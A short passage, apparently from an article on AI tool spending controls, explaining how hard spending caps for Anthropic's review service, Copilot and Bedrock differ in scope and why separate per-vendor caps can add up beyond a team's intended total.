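| Various agent frameworks | Total spending | Alert after the money is spent |

A hard stop can cover less or more than a team expects. Anthropic's review service bills separately from the subscription, so using up a developer's allowance doesn't stop the reviews. Copilot's stop also covers developers' own work. A hundred reviews at the top price of $5 would use up a $500 budget shared with the coding assistant.

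These limits also apply separately. A team that sets a $500 monthly cap with each of three vendors can lose $1,500, even if it thinks of $500 as its total limit for AI tools. Khan points out that Bedrock's cap can't cover other providers or divide a session's budget among several agents. To enforce one total, the team has to send all its model calls through its own gateway, which works only with tools that allow it.
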